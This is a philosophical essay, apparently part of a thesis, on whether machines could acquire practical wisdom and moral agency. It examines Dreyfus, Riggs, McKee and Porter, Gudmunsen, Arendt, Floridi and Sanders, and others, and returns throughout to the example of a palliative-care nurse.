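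This account of how people usually persuade one another is convincing, but people can also persuade others whose mood they do not share. A calm doctor can talk a patient out of a panic, and being calm often helps. A childless midwife can find the right words for a woman in labour. Those who think persuasion needs a shared world will answer that the midwife has at least been in pain and been afraid, so she differs from her patient much less than a machine does. That seems right, but Heidegger gives no way of telling how much difference is too much for persuasion to work.

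### Persuasion, control and moral agency

Riggs's dissertation ties moral agency to the ability to persuade and be persuaded. He worries less about hostile machines than about indifferent ones. He thinks a driverless car incapable of moral consideration would be like a driver who doesn't care whether she or anyone else on the road survives. He also doesn't want distant engineers to make the car's moral decisions, because people at a distance tend to treat someone else's life as a matter of calculation. So he hopes for machines that make moral decisions themselves, and asks what they would need to do so.

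He argues that moral judgement is a kind of interpretation, and that how someone interprets a situation depends on what has persuaded her over the years. People also make and revise their moral standards by justifying their acts to one another, a point he develops from a paper by Maher on "artificial rhetorical agents". An agent that makes moral judgements must therefore be able to persuade and be persuaded. Even a sleek phone persuades people to buy it, but the designers are doing the persuading and the phone is their medium. Similarly, he says, a machine only passes on its programmers' moral decisions under either of the usual methods in machine ethics, which are to write moral rules into it or to train it on thousands of approved cases.

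Riggs argues that present machines deal in control, whereas persuasion requires an understanding of possibility. A person who hears an argument can accept or refuse it, but a machine has to carry out an instruction in code. Riggs thinks digital technology controls its users as well, because software that selects what people see based on what they liked before makes them less likely to meet ideas they don't already hold. He also cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of machines mastering worlds whose rules are clear from the start.

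A moral agent more plausibly needs to be open to persuasion than able to persuade others. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats the fact that people advise, reproach and encourage one another as a sign that even our desires can respond to reason. Suppose the nurse has decided to tell the man everything, and he says he would rather go on hoping until Thursday. If she could give no weight to anything he said, she would be ignoring part of the situation she is supposed to judge. Requiring the ability to persuade others seems too strong, because someone who has lost their speech after a stroke can be patient and fair, and Riggs himself allows that a being unable to communicate might still be good.

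Still, nobody should be able to talk her into some things, such as stealing a patient's morphine. Aristotle also quotes lines from Hesiod that rank the man who understands everything for himself first, the man who listens to good advice second, and the man who does neither last. Someone who always judged rightly would never need persuading, but the rest of us make mistakes we don't notice until another person points them out. So the claim is sound if limited to fallible agents. This limit barely weakens Riggs's argument, because any machine people build is likely to be fallible.

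The bigger difficulty is how much he counts as persuasion. He includes even the colour of a wall, suggesting that people would interpret events in a hospital more darkly if it were painted black. If every influence on interpretation is persuasion, moral agents have to be persuadable, but so is any neural network, because its training data influence how it classifies things. If persuasion means being moved by reasons one could have rejected, the requirement is much more demanding. A machine that changed its answer whenever a user objected would not meet it, because it would yield to bad reasons as well as good ones. But he then has to explain why children, who also learn a good deal by repetition and correction, come to respond to reasons while trained networks do not.

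Riggs explains the difference by *syllapsis*, a Greek word for "grasping" that he takes from commentaries on the early philosopher Heraclitus. It means analysing and synthesising at once, so that one sees both the whole and its parts. People see a bicycle this way without trying. He thinks persuasion requires syllapsis because someone making up her mind has to hold opposites such as good and evil together before she settles on one. It also matters for how people treat one another. Following the philosopher Martin Buber, he distinguishes encountering another person as a whole from experiencing them as a collection of qualities to use. His example of a machine without syllapsis is Deep Dream, a Google program that reworked a picture of a sandwich until it was full of dogs' eyes and noses. The program had only arrangements of parts, he says, and viewers supplied any whole dog they saw.

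He then finds a reason for hope in the way computers store information. A bit is either 0 or 1, and each value means only that the bit does not have the other, though it could change to it. He treats the two values as a unity of opposites, written Φ, and concludes that computers share the principle of syllapsis at the lowest level, even though nobody has yet got them to use it in dealing with the world. This argument is weak, because a light switch that is off could also be on, and it grasps nothing. We can infer very little about what a system of billions of components can understand from the possible states of one component, whether it is a neuron or a bit.

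His evidence that present computers lack syllapsis also has a problem. Citing the halting problem, he says that a child who divides 1 by 3 soon sees that the digits will go on for ever, whereas a computer has to be told to stop. But a short program can do what the child does by keeping a list of remainders and reporting that the digits repeat when the remainder 1 comes up again. Neither a program nor a child can tell for every procedure whether it will go on for ever.

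Riggs thinks a machine with syllapsis is possible only if human thought works this way, and he knows no clear method for building one. Such a machine might come about by accident, as a feature of the arcade game *Space Invaders* did. The game's aliens sped up as the player shot them because the slow hardware had fewer of them to draw, and later games copied the effect on purpose. Riggs's work supports the claim that fallible moral agents need to be open to persuasion, but it gives little reason to think that computers must lack this openness or that they could acquire it.

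### What writing systems leave out

When McKee and Porter examined the question in *Ethics for AI Writing* in 2020, companies were already selling software that wrote to customers and drafted news stories. McKee and Porter, who teach English at Miami University in Ohio, thought much of this software relied on a poor model of communication, in which a writer packs information into a message and a reader unpacks it. They proposed starting instead from the rhetorical context, which includes the audience, the purpose, the ethical understandings between the people involved and the need that makes someone speak. They call this need the exigence, a term from the rhetorician Lloyd Bitzer for something waiting to be done.

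McKee and Porter illustrate this with a conversation recorded by the sociolinguist John Gumperz. A secretary asks a colleague, who is also a secretary, if she will be there for ten minutes, and the colleague tells her to go ahead and take her break. Neither mentions that someone has to stay in the office, because both know it. The exchange works like an enthymeme, and McKee and Porter argue that what the secretaries leave unsaid is typically "not there" in the data a machine writes from.

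McKee and Porter's examples are mostly small failures. A hotel guest waited half an hour because the parking service couldn't find her car. She had put her claim number in a polite sentence, not knowing that a machine would read it. GameChanger, an app, turned the statistics of children's baseball games into stories. The stories never criticised a player, which was tactful, but they would also have left out a loose dog that delayed the game, or an incredible catch by a fielder who had not caught a ball all year. The *Los Angeles Times* used a program called Quakebot to draft reports of earthquakes. The drafts gave the time, place and magnitude very quickly, but they didn't tell readers what to do, which was what they most needed to know. McKee and Porter also criticised GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, because it was meant to produce text that stayed on topic, regardless of whether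 the text made sense to particular readers in their situation.

Much of this no longer applies to later language models. GPT-2 only continued the text it was given, but its successors have also been trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. A user can tell them who will read a text and what it is for, and can answer any clarifying questions they generate. They can easily find a claim number in a polite sentence or explain why "take your break" answers the secretary's question. McKee and Porter wondered whether a machine could ever learn the prior knowledge needed to arrange a lunch date, and an assistant with access to people's calendars can now arrange one.

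People who made this case underestimated how much of the shared background gets written down. A premise that goes unsaid in one conversation turns up in a novel, an advice column or an argument between strangers, and a model trained on enough text can learn to supply it. For example, a model can learn what a returned letter signifies because fiction contains many returned letters.

Better language modelling cannot supply facts that nobody recorded. It would not let a program describe the fielder's catch from a table of scores, though a camera might. A system that reads the ward's notes can use the fact that the man asked about the letter on Monday only if someone wrote it down. Engineers could remove these limits, but only by giving the system access to more of what happens, and there are good reasons to hesitate before putting a microphone by every bed on a palliative ward.

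McKee and Porter also asked developers to practise "critical data awareness", which means asking what the data omit and whether they suit the purpose. Their most serious case was HireVue, whose software scored job applicants from short video interviews, with facial movements making up 29 per cent of the score. They thought the claim that the software was objective made it worse than a biased recruiter. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. More capable software would not have fixed the problem, because a system can analyse faces very accurately and still measure the wrong thing.

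Their other demand, that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, has become harder to meet. The hotel guest could have guessed from the clumsy replies that no human was reading her messages, but machines now write too fluently to be recognized this way. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The listener learns something about ethos from such a notice. If the dying man found out afterwards that a program had composed the line about the letter, he might well feel deceived, even though the line was true, because he had taken it as coming from someone who wished him well.

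## The reply that the limits are technical and may pass

People who think that the limits on machines are technical can grant that humans exercise practical wisdom by living in a human world. They say this shows at most that any agent with practical wisdom would have to live in such a world, not that the agent would have to be human. They reason as we would about learning Finnish. Everybody who speaks Finnish learned it from people who already spoke it, so a learner needs Finnish speakers, but it doesn't follow that a learner needs Finnish parents.

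They add that belonging to a world is a relation that children and newcomers acquire. Suppose a nurse from Manila joins the palliative ward. At first she may not know how long a son in this country can leave a letter unanswered before his silence counts as an answer, or whether a nurse may bring it up. She learns this over two years of shifts, mistakes and corrections from colleagues. Children start with much less of this knowledge, since a newborn doesn't know what a letter or a promise is.

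Neither example transfers easily to machines. The nurse from Manila already had a human world when she learned a second one. The baby had none, but it was born with hunger, a fear of being left alone and an interest in faces, and adults responded to these from the first day. The examples show that people acquire their place in a world, but also that everyone who does so starts with certain traits. The reply therefore depends on whether engineers could give machines those traits or a substitute for them.

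### What machines lack

Memory is the most obvious gap. A language model learns during training, which adjusts its billions of numerical weights, and developers usually keep those weights fixed while people use it. The model can draw on what the user has said so far in a conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless the surrounding software saves notes and feeds them into later conversations, as several products now do.

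In three weeks with the dying man, the nurse learned facts that could be kept in a file, but she also came to hear him differently. When he says "I'm all right" in a certain way, she now knows that he isn't. To get closer to this, engineers would have to let a model's weights keep changing after training. They know how to do that, but a network that learns new material tends to lose some of the old, and a system that learned from everyone who used it would pick up bad lessons along with good ones.

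Giving a machine a body is a more familiar engineering problem. A robot can already move around a building and carry things, and a better one might sit with the man and notice his breathing. Whether it would also need a body that could be harmed is a separate question.

Social standing differs from all of these because engineers cannot build it into a machine. The nurse is entitled to raise the subject of the son partly because she is the patient's nurse. She answers to her managers, she could lose her registration, and people treat her promises as promises. Other people would have to give a machine a comparable position, and they would first want evidence of good judgement. If good judgement requires standing, a machine may seem unable to gain either without already having the other. Student nurses face the same problem, and they overcome it by taking on small responsibilities under supervision.

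### What Dreyfus said a machine would need

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Hubert Dreyfus (2007) described the missing equipment in detail and explained why he did not expect anyone to build it. He reviewed several attempts to design machines along Heidegger's lines, each of which had to deal with the frame problem. When something in the world changes, a program that stores facts has to work out which of them need updating, and it cannot check them all.

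Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that continually consulted their sensors rather than keeping an internal model of their surroundings, which could go out of date. Dreyfus thought this an important advance, but the robots reacted only to a few fixed features, much as ants do, and they did not learn. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then began work on a humanoid robot called Cog, which was supposed to speak and coordinate its eyes and hands. According to Dreyfus, it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. He quotes his brother as saying that measuring progress this way is like crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards the moon.

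Philip Agre and David Chapman took another approach with Pengi, a program that played a computer game in which penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented things by the role they played for the player at that moment, so different blocks could fill the same role at different times. This comes closer to Heidegger's account of the hammer. But Pengi still responded to each situation according to a fixed rule, and it learned nothing from playing.

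Dreyfus had more hope for the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who studied how rabbits perceive smells. When a hungry rabbit finds a carrot, connections between neurons in its olfactory bulb grow stronger, depending on how well the carrot satisfied its need. The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, activity spreads through the whole bulb and then settles into a characteristic pattern, much as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Freeman calls such a pattern an attractor. It reflects what carrots have meant to this rabbit more than the chemistry of the smell. Learning a new smell also shifts all the other patterns a little. Because the rabbit's past has already changed how it perceives the situation, it does not have to search a store of facts for the relevant ones.

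Dreyfus thought something similar happens in people. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but feels drawn to open a window when the room gets too warm. In his earlier book, he had described people betting on horses who recognise that a jockey's quarrel with the owner may matter, even though they have never had to consider one before. He had found this ability almost magical, and Freeman's account made it seem possible to explain.

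It also seemed possible to run on a computer. The brain's jumps from one pattern to another are discrete events that numbers can represent, and Freeman had programmed a model of them. Dreyfus accepted this. His remaining objection was that carrots matter to a rabbit because it is a rabbit and gets hungry. For things to matter to a machine as they do to people, its program would have to include a body very like ours, with our "needs, desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving, cultural background". He concluded that such detailed models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

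On this evidence, Dreyfus's own claim about machines was contingent. He described what builders would have to model, allowed that a computer could model the brain's part in it, and predicted that nobody would manage the rest. This is a weaker claim than saying that no computation could ever produce engagement in a world. It also fits the advice he gave in 1965, which Jeffrey White summarises in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”* (2018). Dreyfus said then that there was nothing to be done "directly" towards machines with human-like intelligence, and that researchers should aim at a partnership in which computers did what they did best. The word "directly" suggests that he did not think the goal was incoherent.

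However much hardware improves, though, a machine will still need a body and motivations like ours to meet Dreyfus's standard. In a note, he also limits himself to the kind of significance that people share with animals, and sets aside the meaning found only in the lives of beings who take a stand on who they are. The dying father's wish to be reconciled with his son is meaning of this second kind. So Dreyfus's concession, which covers how a rabbit picks out a carrot, may not extend to how the nurse picks out this evening as important.

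Later events have weakened one part of the forecast. Dreyfus assumed that a machine could cope with changing relevance only if it contained a detailed description of human bodies and motives. But language models trained on text will treat a jockey's quarrel as relevant to a bet, even though no one programmed a body into them. Freeman's contrast with computer memory, where a new item leaves the old ones unchanged, doesn't fit them either, because each training step changes weights that many other responses depend on. A system seems able to pick out relevant facts in a description without having needs like ours, though this doesn't suggest that the result of the race matters to it.

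### Practical wisdom as a goal for engineers

John Sullins's three conditions for robot moral agency don't require a human world, but he thinks robots need practical wisdom if they are to share people's daily lives. In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, he describes practical wisdom as the skill of quickly separating the few right actions in a social situation from the many inappropriate ones. Sullins says that any situation of real consequence comes up only once in a person's lifetime, so past cases are not enough to deduce the right response. A social robot has only its programming and machine learning to go on. If practical wisdom is real and neither can provide it, people will never have meaningful relationships with such robots.

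The premise about unrepeatable situations applies to the nurse as well. She has never cared for this man before and has only her past to draw on, yet she can judge well. So the novelty of a case cannot by itself exclude a robot. Excluding it would require a difference between how she uses her past and how the robot uses its own. Sullins turns to the American philosopher John Dewey, who tried to ground practical wisdom in nature. If Dewey succeeded, practical wisdom need not belong only to humans. But a rabbit is also part of nature, so someone would still have to show that a robot can do what Dewey described.

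Sullins has since worked with roboticists at the University of Palermo on robots that reason aloud, a process the researchers call inner speech. Chella, Pipitone and Sullins (2024), in *Competent moral reasoning in robot applications*, report preliminary tests of the idea on an ethical problem. They expect teams of people and machines to reach more ethical outcomes when the machine shares its reasoning. Pipitone, Seidita and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking practical wisdom through the inner voice of robots*, studied whether hearing such a robot improves people's practical wisdom, and they describe their preliminary results as promising. A post about the study, *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, presents it as a significant step towards artificial phronesis. That seems too generous, because something can improve a person's judgement without having judgement of its own,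 as a good novel about a dying father might do for a nurse.

A more relevant proposal, *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design* (Pipitone, Chella and De Caro, 2026), outlines a robot that weighs alternative actions in inner speech, reflects on the results and refines its practical judgement through experience. This directly addresses the gap in continuous learning, though so far it is a framework rather than a demonstration that a robot's judgement matures. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) also proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition, based on theories of virtue.

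Shannon Vallor also thinks engineers should aim at artificial practical wisdom, though she calls it "materially unrealizable for the foreseeable future." She defends it as a regulative ideal, a standard that guides and corrects work even if nobody ever meets it. She compares the project to designing an automated legal aid program with the wisdom of a Supreme Court judge as the specification. The closest thing she could find in a machine was the Go program AlphaGo, which was excellent at finding means to a fixed end but had no grasp of Go's place in the wider world, however often it played. The ideal is useful because it stops engineers from mistaking something simpler for the whole of ethics. If a hospital bought software that reduced every disclosure to a distress score, someone with Vallor's ideal in mind could say what was missing. But her argument gives no evidence that artificial practical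 wisdom is possible, since people can aim at perfect fairness without thinking it attainable.

Selmer Bringsjord proposes a different kind of limit. He thinks engineers can build only a "zombie" version of practical wisdom, which he describes as holistic, affective, balanced and creative reasoning. Engineers who work by computational logic must first formalise whatever they want to build, and his view rests on a first attempt to formalise practical wisdom. More memory or a better body would not remove this limit, because they would improve the robot's behaviour, and a zombie already behaves as well as a person. A defender of the reply has to argue either that practical wisdom does not require the inner life a zombie lacks or that a machine could have one too.

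### Gudmunsen's evolved agents

Seyed Zacharus Gudmunsen (2023) takes the first of these lines in *Artificial Moral Agency*. He argues that a moral agent must have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. One of his reasons is that people competently judge which beings are moral agents without knowing which non-humans are conscious. That isn't conclusive, since people can apply a concept well for centuries before they learn its conditions. He is mainly interested in autonomy, however. He holds that machines could be moral agents in principle, but that none yet are because none combines autonomy with responsiveness to reasons.

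To show the difficulty, Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine that applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations. He grants that it responds to moral reasons as people do, but argues that it is not responsible for what it does because it always defers to the people whose decisions it contains. He extends the point to design in general with a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves working hard. Her colleague Beth does not, until scientists hired by the dean secretly give her Ann's values. Beth then works just as hard and endorses her new life. Her mind now resembles Ann's, yet many people think she is no longer autonomous. Gudmunsen concludes that autonomy depends on history. The causal source of an autonomous agent's actions cannot be another agent, but for most machines it is their designers.

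Gudmunsen's solution is to let artificial agents evolve. Researchers already study evolution in Avida, a program in which small digital organisms copy themselves with mutations and compete. Avida organisms have evolved the ability to solve a complex logical problem by first evolving simpler abilities, some of which put them at a disadvantage until the full ability emerged. In another experiment, organisms that helped their genetic relatives did better than those that helped everyone or no one. Gudmunsen still does not consider these organisms autonomous, because the experimenters set the environment and the possible mutations to answer their own question. He therefore proposes much richer simulated worlds, with their own physics and changing climates. Designers would generate these worlds automatically, choose among them at random and then leave them alone.

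He expects cooperation to evolve there because it is useful in so many environments, perhaps followed in time by something like the social life of chimpanzees. Moral concepts are harder to evolve, since they have evolved only once on Earth. He therefore suggests joining the evolved creature to a language model, which would put the creature's reasoning into concepts.

The creature would still know only its own simulated world, so Gudmunsen suggests a translator that turns real situations into terms the creature can process. Suppose the situation involves an unanswered letter from an estranged son. Whoever built the translator would have to decide whether the nearest match in the simulation was a missed signal, a withheld share of food or an insult, and that decision would already contain most of the judgement the nurse needs. Gudmunsen sees that such choices could bias the result, but a more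 basic problem is that all the knowledge of the human world would be in the translator rather than the creature.

Gudmunsen would mind this less than most defenders of the reply would, because he wants artificial moral agents partly for their non-human point of view, which he hopes would expose errors that all humans share. That aim conflicts with the comparison to children and newcomers. If a company trained a robot among patients until it was a good ward assistant, the training might give the robot a place in the human world, but by Gudmunsen's test the company would then be the source of its actions, whereas an evolved creature might pass the test without understanding anything about hospitals.

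### Which facts about humans are fixed?

Those who think the limits are permanent may say that they follow from fixed facts about humans. These could be biological facts, such as that people have parents and feel pain, or facts about the circumstances in which people have to live. It could also be true by definition that only humans can live in the human world, but that wouldn't settle whether machines could live in a world just like the human one.

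In *The Human Condition* (1958), the German-American political thinker Hannah Arendt wrote that action, by which she meant what people do and say among others, depends on birth, death and plurality. Birth matters because each newcomer can begin something that nobody could have predicted. Plurality means that people are alike enough to understand one another, yet no two are ever the same. Arendt denied that such conditions add up to a human nature. She said that people who emigrated to another planet and lived under conditions entirely of their own making would still be human. So she gives little support to the idea that facts about humans are permanently fixed, although she does think that human action as we know it depends on these conditions.

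Engineers could change some of these limits more easily than others. A machine's existence would have an end if nobody could back up or copy what it had learned, although the machine might not care. A machine could also arrive, as a baby does, in a world that was there before it. But Arendt also requires a newcomer to be able to begin something, and producing unpredictable output, as dice do, is not enough.

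Plurality looks like the hardest condition for engineers to meet. If a thousand wards used the same model, the copies would be neither one colleague nor a thousand different ones. Engineers could let each copy learn separately until they differed, but Arendt also connected life among others with promising and forgiving. The nurse can promise the man she will be there on Thursday. A system that its maker might replace before then cannot make that promise in the same sense, and changing this would take new laws and customs as well as new machines. Arendt thought that the brain power of the giant computers of her day could not build a world, but she had logical calculation in mind, so we can't infer from this what she would have thought of a machine that lived under the other conditions.

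### Three rejoinders

Even if a machine came to live in a world, critics could object that its world would not be ours. This objection is strong against Gudmunsen's evolved creatures. Aristotle said that the practical wisdom of any creature concerns its own good, so they might be wise about their own lives but not know how to help a patient. The objection is weaker against a machine that had worked for years among people. The nurse from Manila, a patient deaf from birth and a six-year-old do not live in quite the same world either, yet they understand one another well enough for many purposes. The critics need to identify a difference that matters for a particular judgement. Never having had a father might be such a difference in this case, but some excellent nurses grew up without a father.

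A second rejoinder is that if computation itself is the obstacle, no amount of engineering will remove it. This is true, and it would defeat the reply if critics could show that computation is the obstacle. Groff and Symons try to show this on the grounds that practical wisdom is based on neither rules nor generalisation. Riggs also thinks present machines lack something essential, but concludes that they could in principle acquire it. Dreyfus's paper does not support the claim that computation itself is the obstacle.

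John Searle, an American philosopher, is more useful to the critics. In a passage from 1980 that Gudmunsen quotes at the start of his thesis, Searle says that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the relevant causes in the brain, but that nothing thinks *solely* because it runs the right program. A defender of the reply can accept this and point out that a robot with a body, a history and a position on the ward is more than a program. Searle anticipated that answer and said that a camera would only supply the program with more symbols. He was right only if a body and a history cannot give symbols a meaning that they lack on their own, and neither side can take its answer to that question for granted. So far, the critics have shown only that there may be an obstacle.

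Critics might also say, sometimes fairly, that a machine changed enough to qualify would no longer be what they meant by a computer. Dreyfus compared early AI to alchemy, and physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from other metals, but only by means that no alchemist had. If the first artificial agent with practical wisdom were made of living neurons, the critics would have been right to doubt that computers could have it, even though something artificial could, as the defenders claimed.

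The point becomes unfair if critics decide what they meant by "computer" only after seeing the machine. Dreyfus's early arguments were about programs that apply explicit rules to separate facts. If "computer" meant only those programs, the criticism already doesn't apply to present language models, and few critics want to say so. A robot that learned on a ward using a neural network would still be a computing system, because trained networks compute too. A critic who wants to exclude it has to say now which feature of the network disqualifies it.

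### From "not ruled out" to "possible"

The reply works against anyone who argues that only humans could have practical wisdom because of how humans acquire it. It is weaker as an argument that machines could have it, because a failed proof of impossibility leaves the question open. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to square the circle with ruler and compass before Ferdinand von Lindemann's work in 1882 showed that it was impossible.

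One weakness of this reply is its assumption that if each of these limits can change, they can all change together. Gudmunsen's work shows why this needs an argument. His Moral Decision Machine responds to reasons but isn't autonomous, while his evolved creatures might be autonomous without responding to the reasons that matter to people. Training exposes a machine to more of our world, but it also instils more of its makers' purposes. Defenders of the reply could reject Gudmunsen's test, perhaps by arguing that training can become an upbringing once the learner has some say in it. They would then have to explain what it would mean for a machine to have a say.

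They also have to define engagement in a world precisely enough for someone to check whether a machine has it. Memory, learning, a body and standing are only a list of differences between present machines and people. A robot could have all of them and still treat the dying man as one more task. If the list left out what makes the difference, engineers relying on it could not tell that anything was missing.

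Finally, the comparison with newcomers needs a case in which the learner did not start out as a human infant. A robot's year on the ward would be better evidence if one bad evening with one patient changed what it noticed about quite different patients, without anyone labelling the mistake for it, and if it could explain the change to the nurses in a way that sometimes changed their minds and sometimes its own. Making fewer mistakes by the end of the year would not be enough, because a better thermostat also makes fewer mistakes.

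## The view that agents need not share the human world

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) defend what they call "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. On this view, someone watching a robot's year on the ward need only ask whether it acted and whether its actions helped or harmed anyone, not whether it had come to understand the patients. Floridi later restated the argument, with worked examples, in the chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature*.

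### Agents at a level of abstraction

People describe the same thing differently for different purposes. An owner might talk about a car's anti-theft device, a mechanic about its engine, and an economist about the price of its spare parts. Floridi and Sanders call each of these a level of abstraction, meaning a chosen set of features to observe, each with a defined range of values. They hold that nothing is an agent absolutely, but only at some level. At a given level, a system has a state (the values of all the observed features at that moment) and rules that take it from one state to the next. The system is an agent if it has three properties:

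- **Interactivity:** the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without anything outside prompting the change.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi illustrates this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes around 1960. Menace has a box for each of about 300 positions, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. An operator picks a bead at random to choose the move. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes the beads it played. If it wins or draws, he adds more beads of the same colours, which makes those moves more likely, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

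Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees no learning. A spectator who watches a whole tournament sees its way of playing change, so at that level Menace is adaptive and counts as an agent. But someone who can also look inside the boxes finds that the rule was always to draw a bead at random and that only the number of beads changed, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

An ordinary wall thermostat fails the test at most levels. If we can see both the temperature and the heater, the thermostat is interactive, but it isn't autonomous or adaptive, because it switches only in response to the temperature and always by the same rule. If we can see only the heater, it seems to switch itself on, so the thermostat looks autonomous but not interactive. Floridi imagines a hospital thermostat that also monitors how the patients are doing. He would not call it an agent unless it could also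 act unprompted and revise its criteria for heating the ward.

A language-model agent is a harder case. It is a language model that can use tools such as files and email to carry out tasks. Suppose the ward uses one to keep families informed. At the level of the dying man's sister, it has all three properties, because over a month she finds that it replies to her, sends her news she hadn't asked for, and stops using a phrase that upset her.

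An engineer might disagree. If she considers only the model, she won't find it autonomous, because it computes nothing until the surrounding software gives it text. If she includes that software, she will, because the system goes through many steps between one outside event and the next. Either way, she won't find it adaptive, because the model's weights stayed fixed all month. The phrase disappeared because the software had saved a note that the sister disliked it, and that note does the same job as the beads in the matchbox.

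The nurse might not pass at every level either. A scientist who could observe every synapse might describe all her learning as a brain changing state under unchanging laws. Floridi leaves open whether anyone could model people this way. His account is compatible with this result, but then someone has to say which level is right for a given purpose. He thinks levels can be compared and ranked, and that the user's level suits most modern software because users cannot inspect the code. This reason is odd because it would mean that a company could turn its agent into a mere mechanism by publishing the code, even if the sister noticed no difference.

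*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues that we should also consider a system from the designer's level. If a fixed table controls the system and the system cannot modify the table, then at that level the system is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. This approach works well for matchboxes but less well for trained networks, because an engineer can see every weight in a network and still be unable to tell what it will write to the sister.

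For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil. Floridi describes two agents, H and W, seen on a hospital security camera. Both record data about patients, adjust the room temperature and change their procedures when treatments fail. Then H kills a patient, while W cures one. One agent is a human and the other a machine, but the camera doesn't show which is which. Floridi thinks that a viewer who cannot tell them apart should accept both as moral agents. The viewer could reply that the camera doesn't show what he most wants to know, such as whether H killed the patient by mistake or on purpose.

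Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to judge whether such an agent is good. Someone chooses a function of the observed features and a tolerance, and the agent is good as long as the function's value never exceeds the tolerance. For the hospital thermostat, the function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For a spam filter, it could be the percentage of messages misplaced. Floridi says that human beings use their ethical judgement to set the tolerance. So a machine could be morally good in this sense without any practical wisdom, if the people who set its tolerance had some. It is hard to think of a threshold for the nurse's choice between tonight and Thursday, because most of her difficulty is in working out what would count as doing well by this man.

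### Other minds and appearances

Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, objects to requiring inner states for moral agency, even though most people would say they are what distinguishes the nurse from a thermostat. He argues that this requirement runs into the problem of other minds, the puzzle of how anyone can know that other people have experiences. We treat one another as moral agents without having solved it. Tollon therefore proposes a standard based on functionalism, the view that something is a mind or an agent because of what its states do, whatever it is made of. He also goes further than Floridi and Sanders in thinking that a machine may one day be morally responsible for something for which no human is, whether or not anyone could punish the machine.

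This argument is too quick to infer what agency requires from what we can check. Nobody can look inside a witness to see whether he is lying, but lying still requires an intention to deceive. We also have evidence about other people beyond their behaviour. They have bodies and brains like ours, and they learned to talk about pain partly by being hurt. A language model learned to write about pain from people who had felt it, and it might well produce the same sentences whether or not it felt anything. So we are much less uncertain about the nurse than about the machine. Still, Tollon is right that using inner states as a practical test requires some outward sign of them.

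In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2009) starts from the same puzzle but thinks Floridi and Sanders set the bar for moral agency too low. He wants to keep the intuition that morality has some special relation to human beings. So he leaves open whether any machine really is a moral agent and asks how machines appear to the people who deal with them. Dog owners treat their dogs as if they had wills of their own. A court cannot look inside a defendant for free will, so it reconstructs the crime from evidence of how the people involved behaved. Coeckelbergh calls the agency and responsibility we ascribe on the basis of appearances "virtual". He thinks we are justified in ascribing them to machines to the extent that the machines appear similar to us, though any blame that follows should be virtual too. He adds that people can make these ascriptions well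 or badly, just as some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others.

The courtroom is a poor example for him. Jurors who change their minds after reading the defendant's diary do so because they think it reveals what the defendant really intended. They treat appearances as evidence of that intention, which is how they tell a better reconstruction from a worse one. His proposal also makes virtual agency easy to manufacture. If the hospital gave its assistant a warm voice and a first name, the assistant would seem more human and so acquire more virtual responsibility, even if it sent the same messages.

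### Audiences and devices

Carolyn Miller came to the idea of attribution by thinking about audiences. In *What Can Automation Tell Us About Agency?* (2007), she asked teachers of writing and speaking what they thought of automated assessment, and imagined a product called AutoSpeech-Easy that would grade students' speeches on their words, body language and expressiveness. The teachers disliked machine grading, and Miller thought this was mainly because it seemed to remove agency from the audience rather than from the speaker. A student who speaks to a grading system has nobody to persuade. Similarly, if the dying man recorded a message for his son and the hospital's software scored it for warmth, he would not have been talking to the software, even if the score was fair.

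Miller concludes that agency is the "kinetic energy of performance". It arises when speaker and audience each attribute agency to the other, and it belongs to the event rather than to either of them. She regards these attributions as moral judgements, made out of decency and respect, and in 2007 she thought nobody was obliged to extend them to machines.

Many people now attribute agency to machines anyway. Millions use companion chatbots such as Replika, and Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, note that many users find these relationships deeply meaningful. If mutual attribution creates agency, as Miller holds, these users have supplied half of what is required, but it is unclear whether a chatbot attributes anything to them. Her account also seems circular, because attributing agency is itself something an agent does. Another rhetorician, Thomas Rickert, objected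 that she makes human beings the final judges of what can be an agent.

Reid (2020), in *Synthetic Speech and Negotiation*, builds on Rickert's alternative, in which agency arises from the relations between people and things. Reid examines how the digital assistant Siri spoke. Its engineers recorded a professional voice for 10 to 20 hours, divided the recordings into small units of sound, and used neural networks to choose which units to play for a given text. Reid considers this a very modest rhetorical capacity, because the speech system determined only how to pronounce words that came from elsewhere. But people also produce speech sounds by processes they aren't conscious of, so he thinks rhetoric can occur without conscious thought.

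Suppose the ward's assistant rewords the father's message and the son's phone reads it aloud. Reid's approach describes this well, because the father, the assistant and the phone all contribute to what the son hears. Machines contribute more than they did in 2020, now that language models can also compose the words. But if the son hears that he will be welcome, he will want to know whether his father said so, and he can't tell from a list of contributors whose promise it was.

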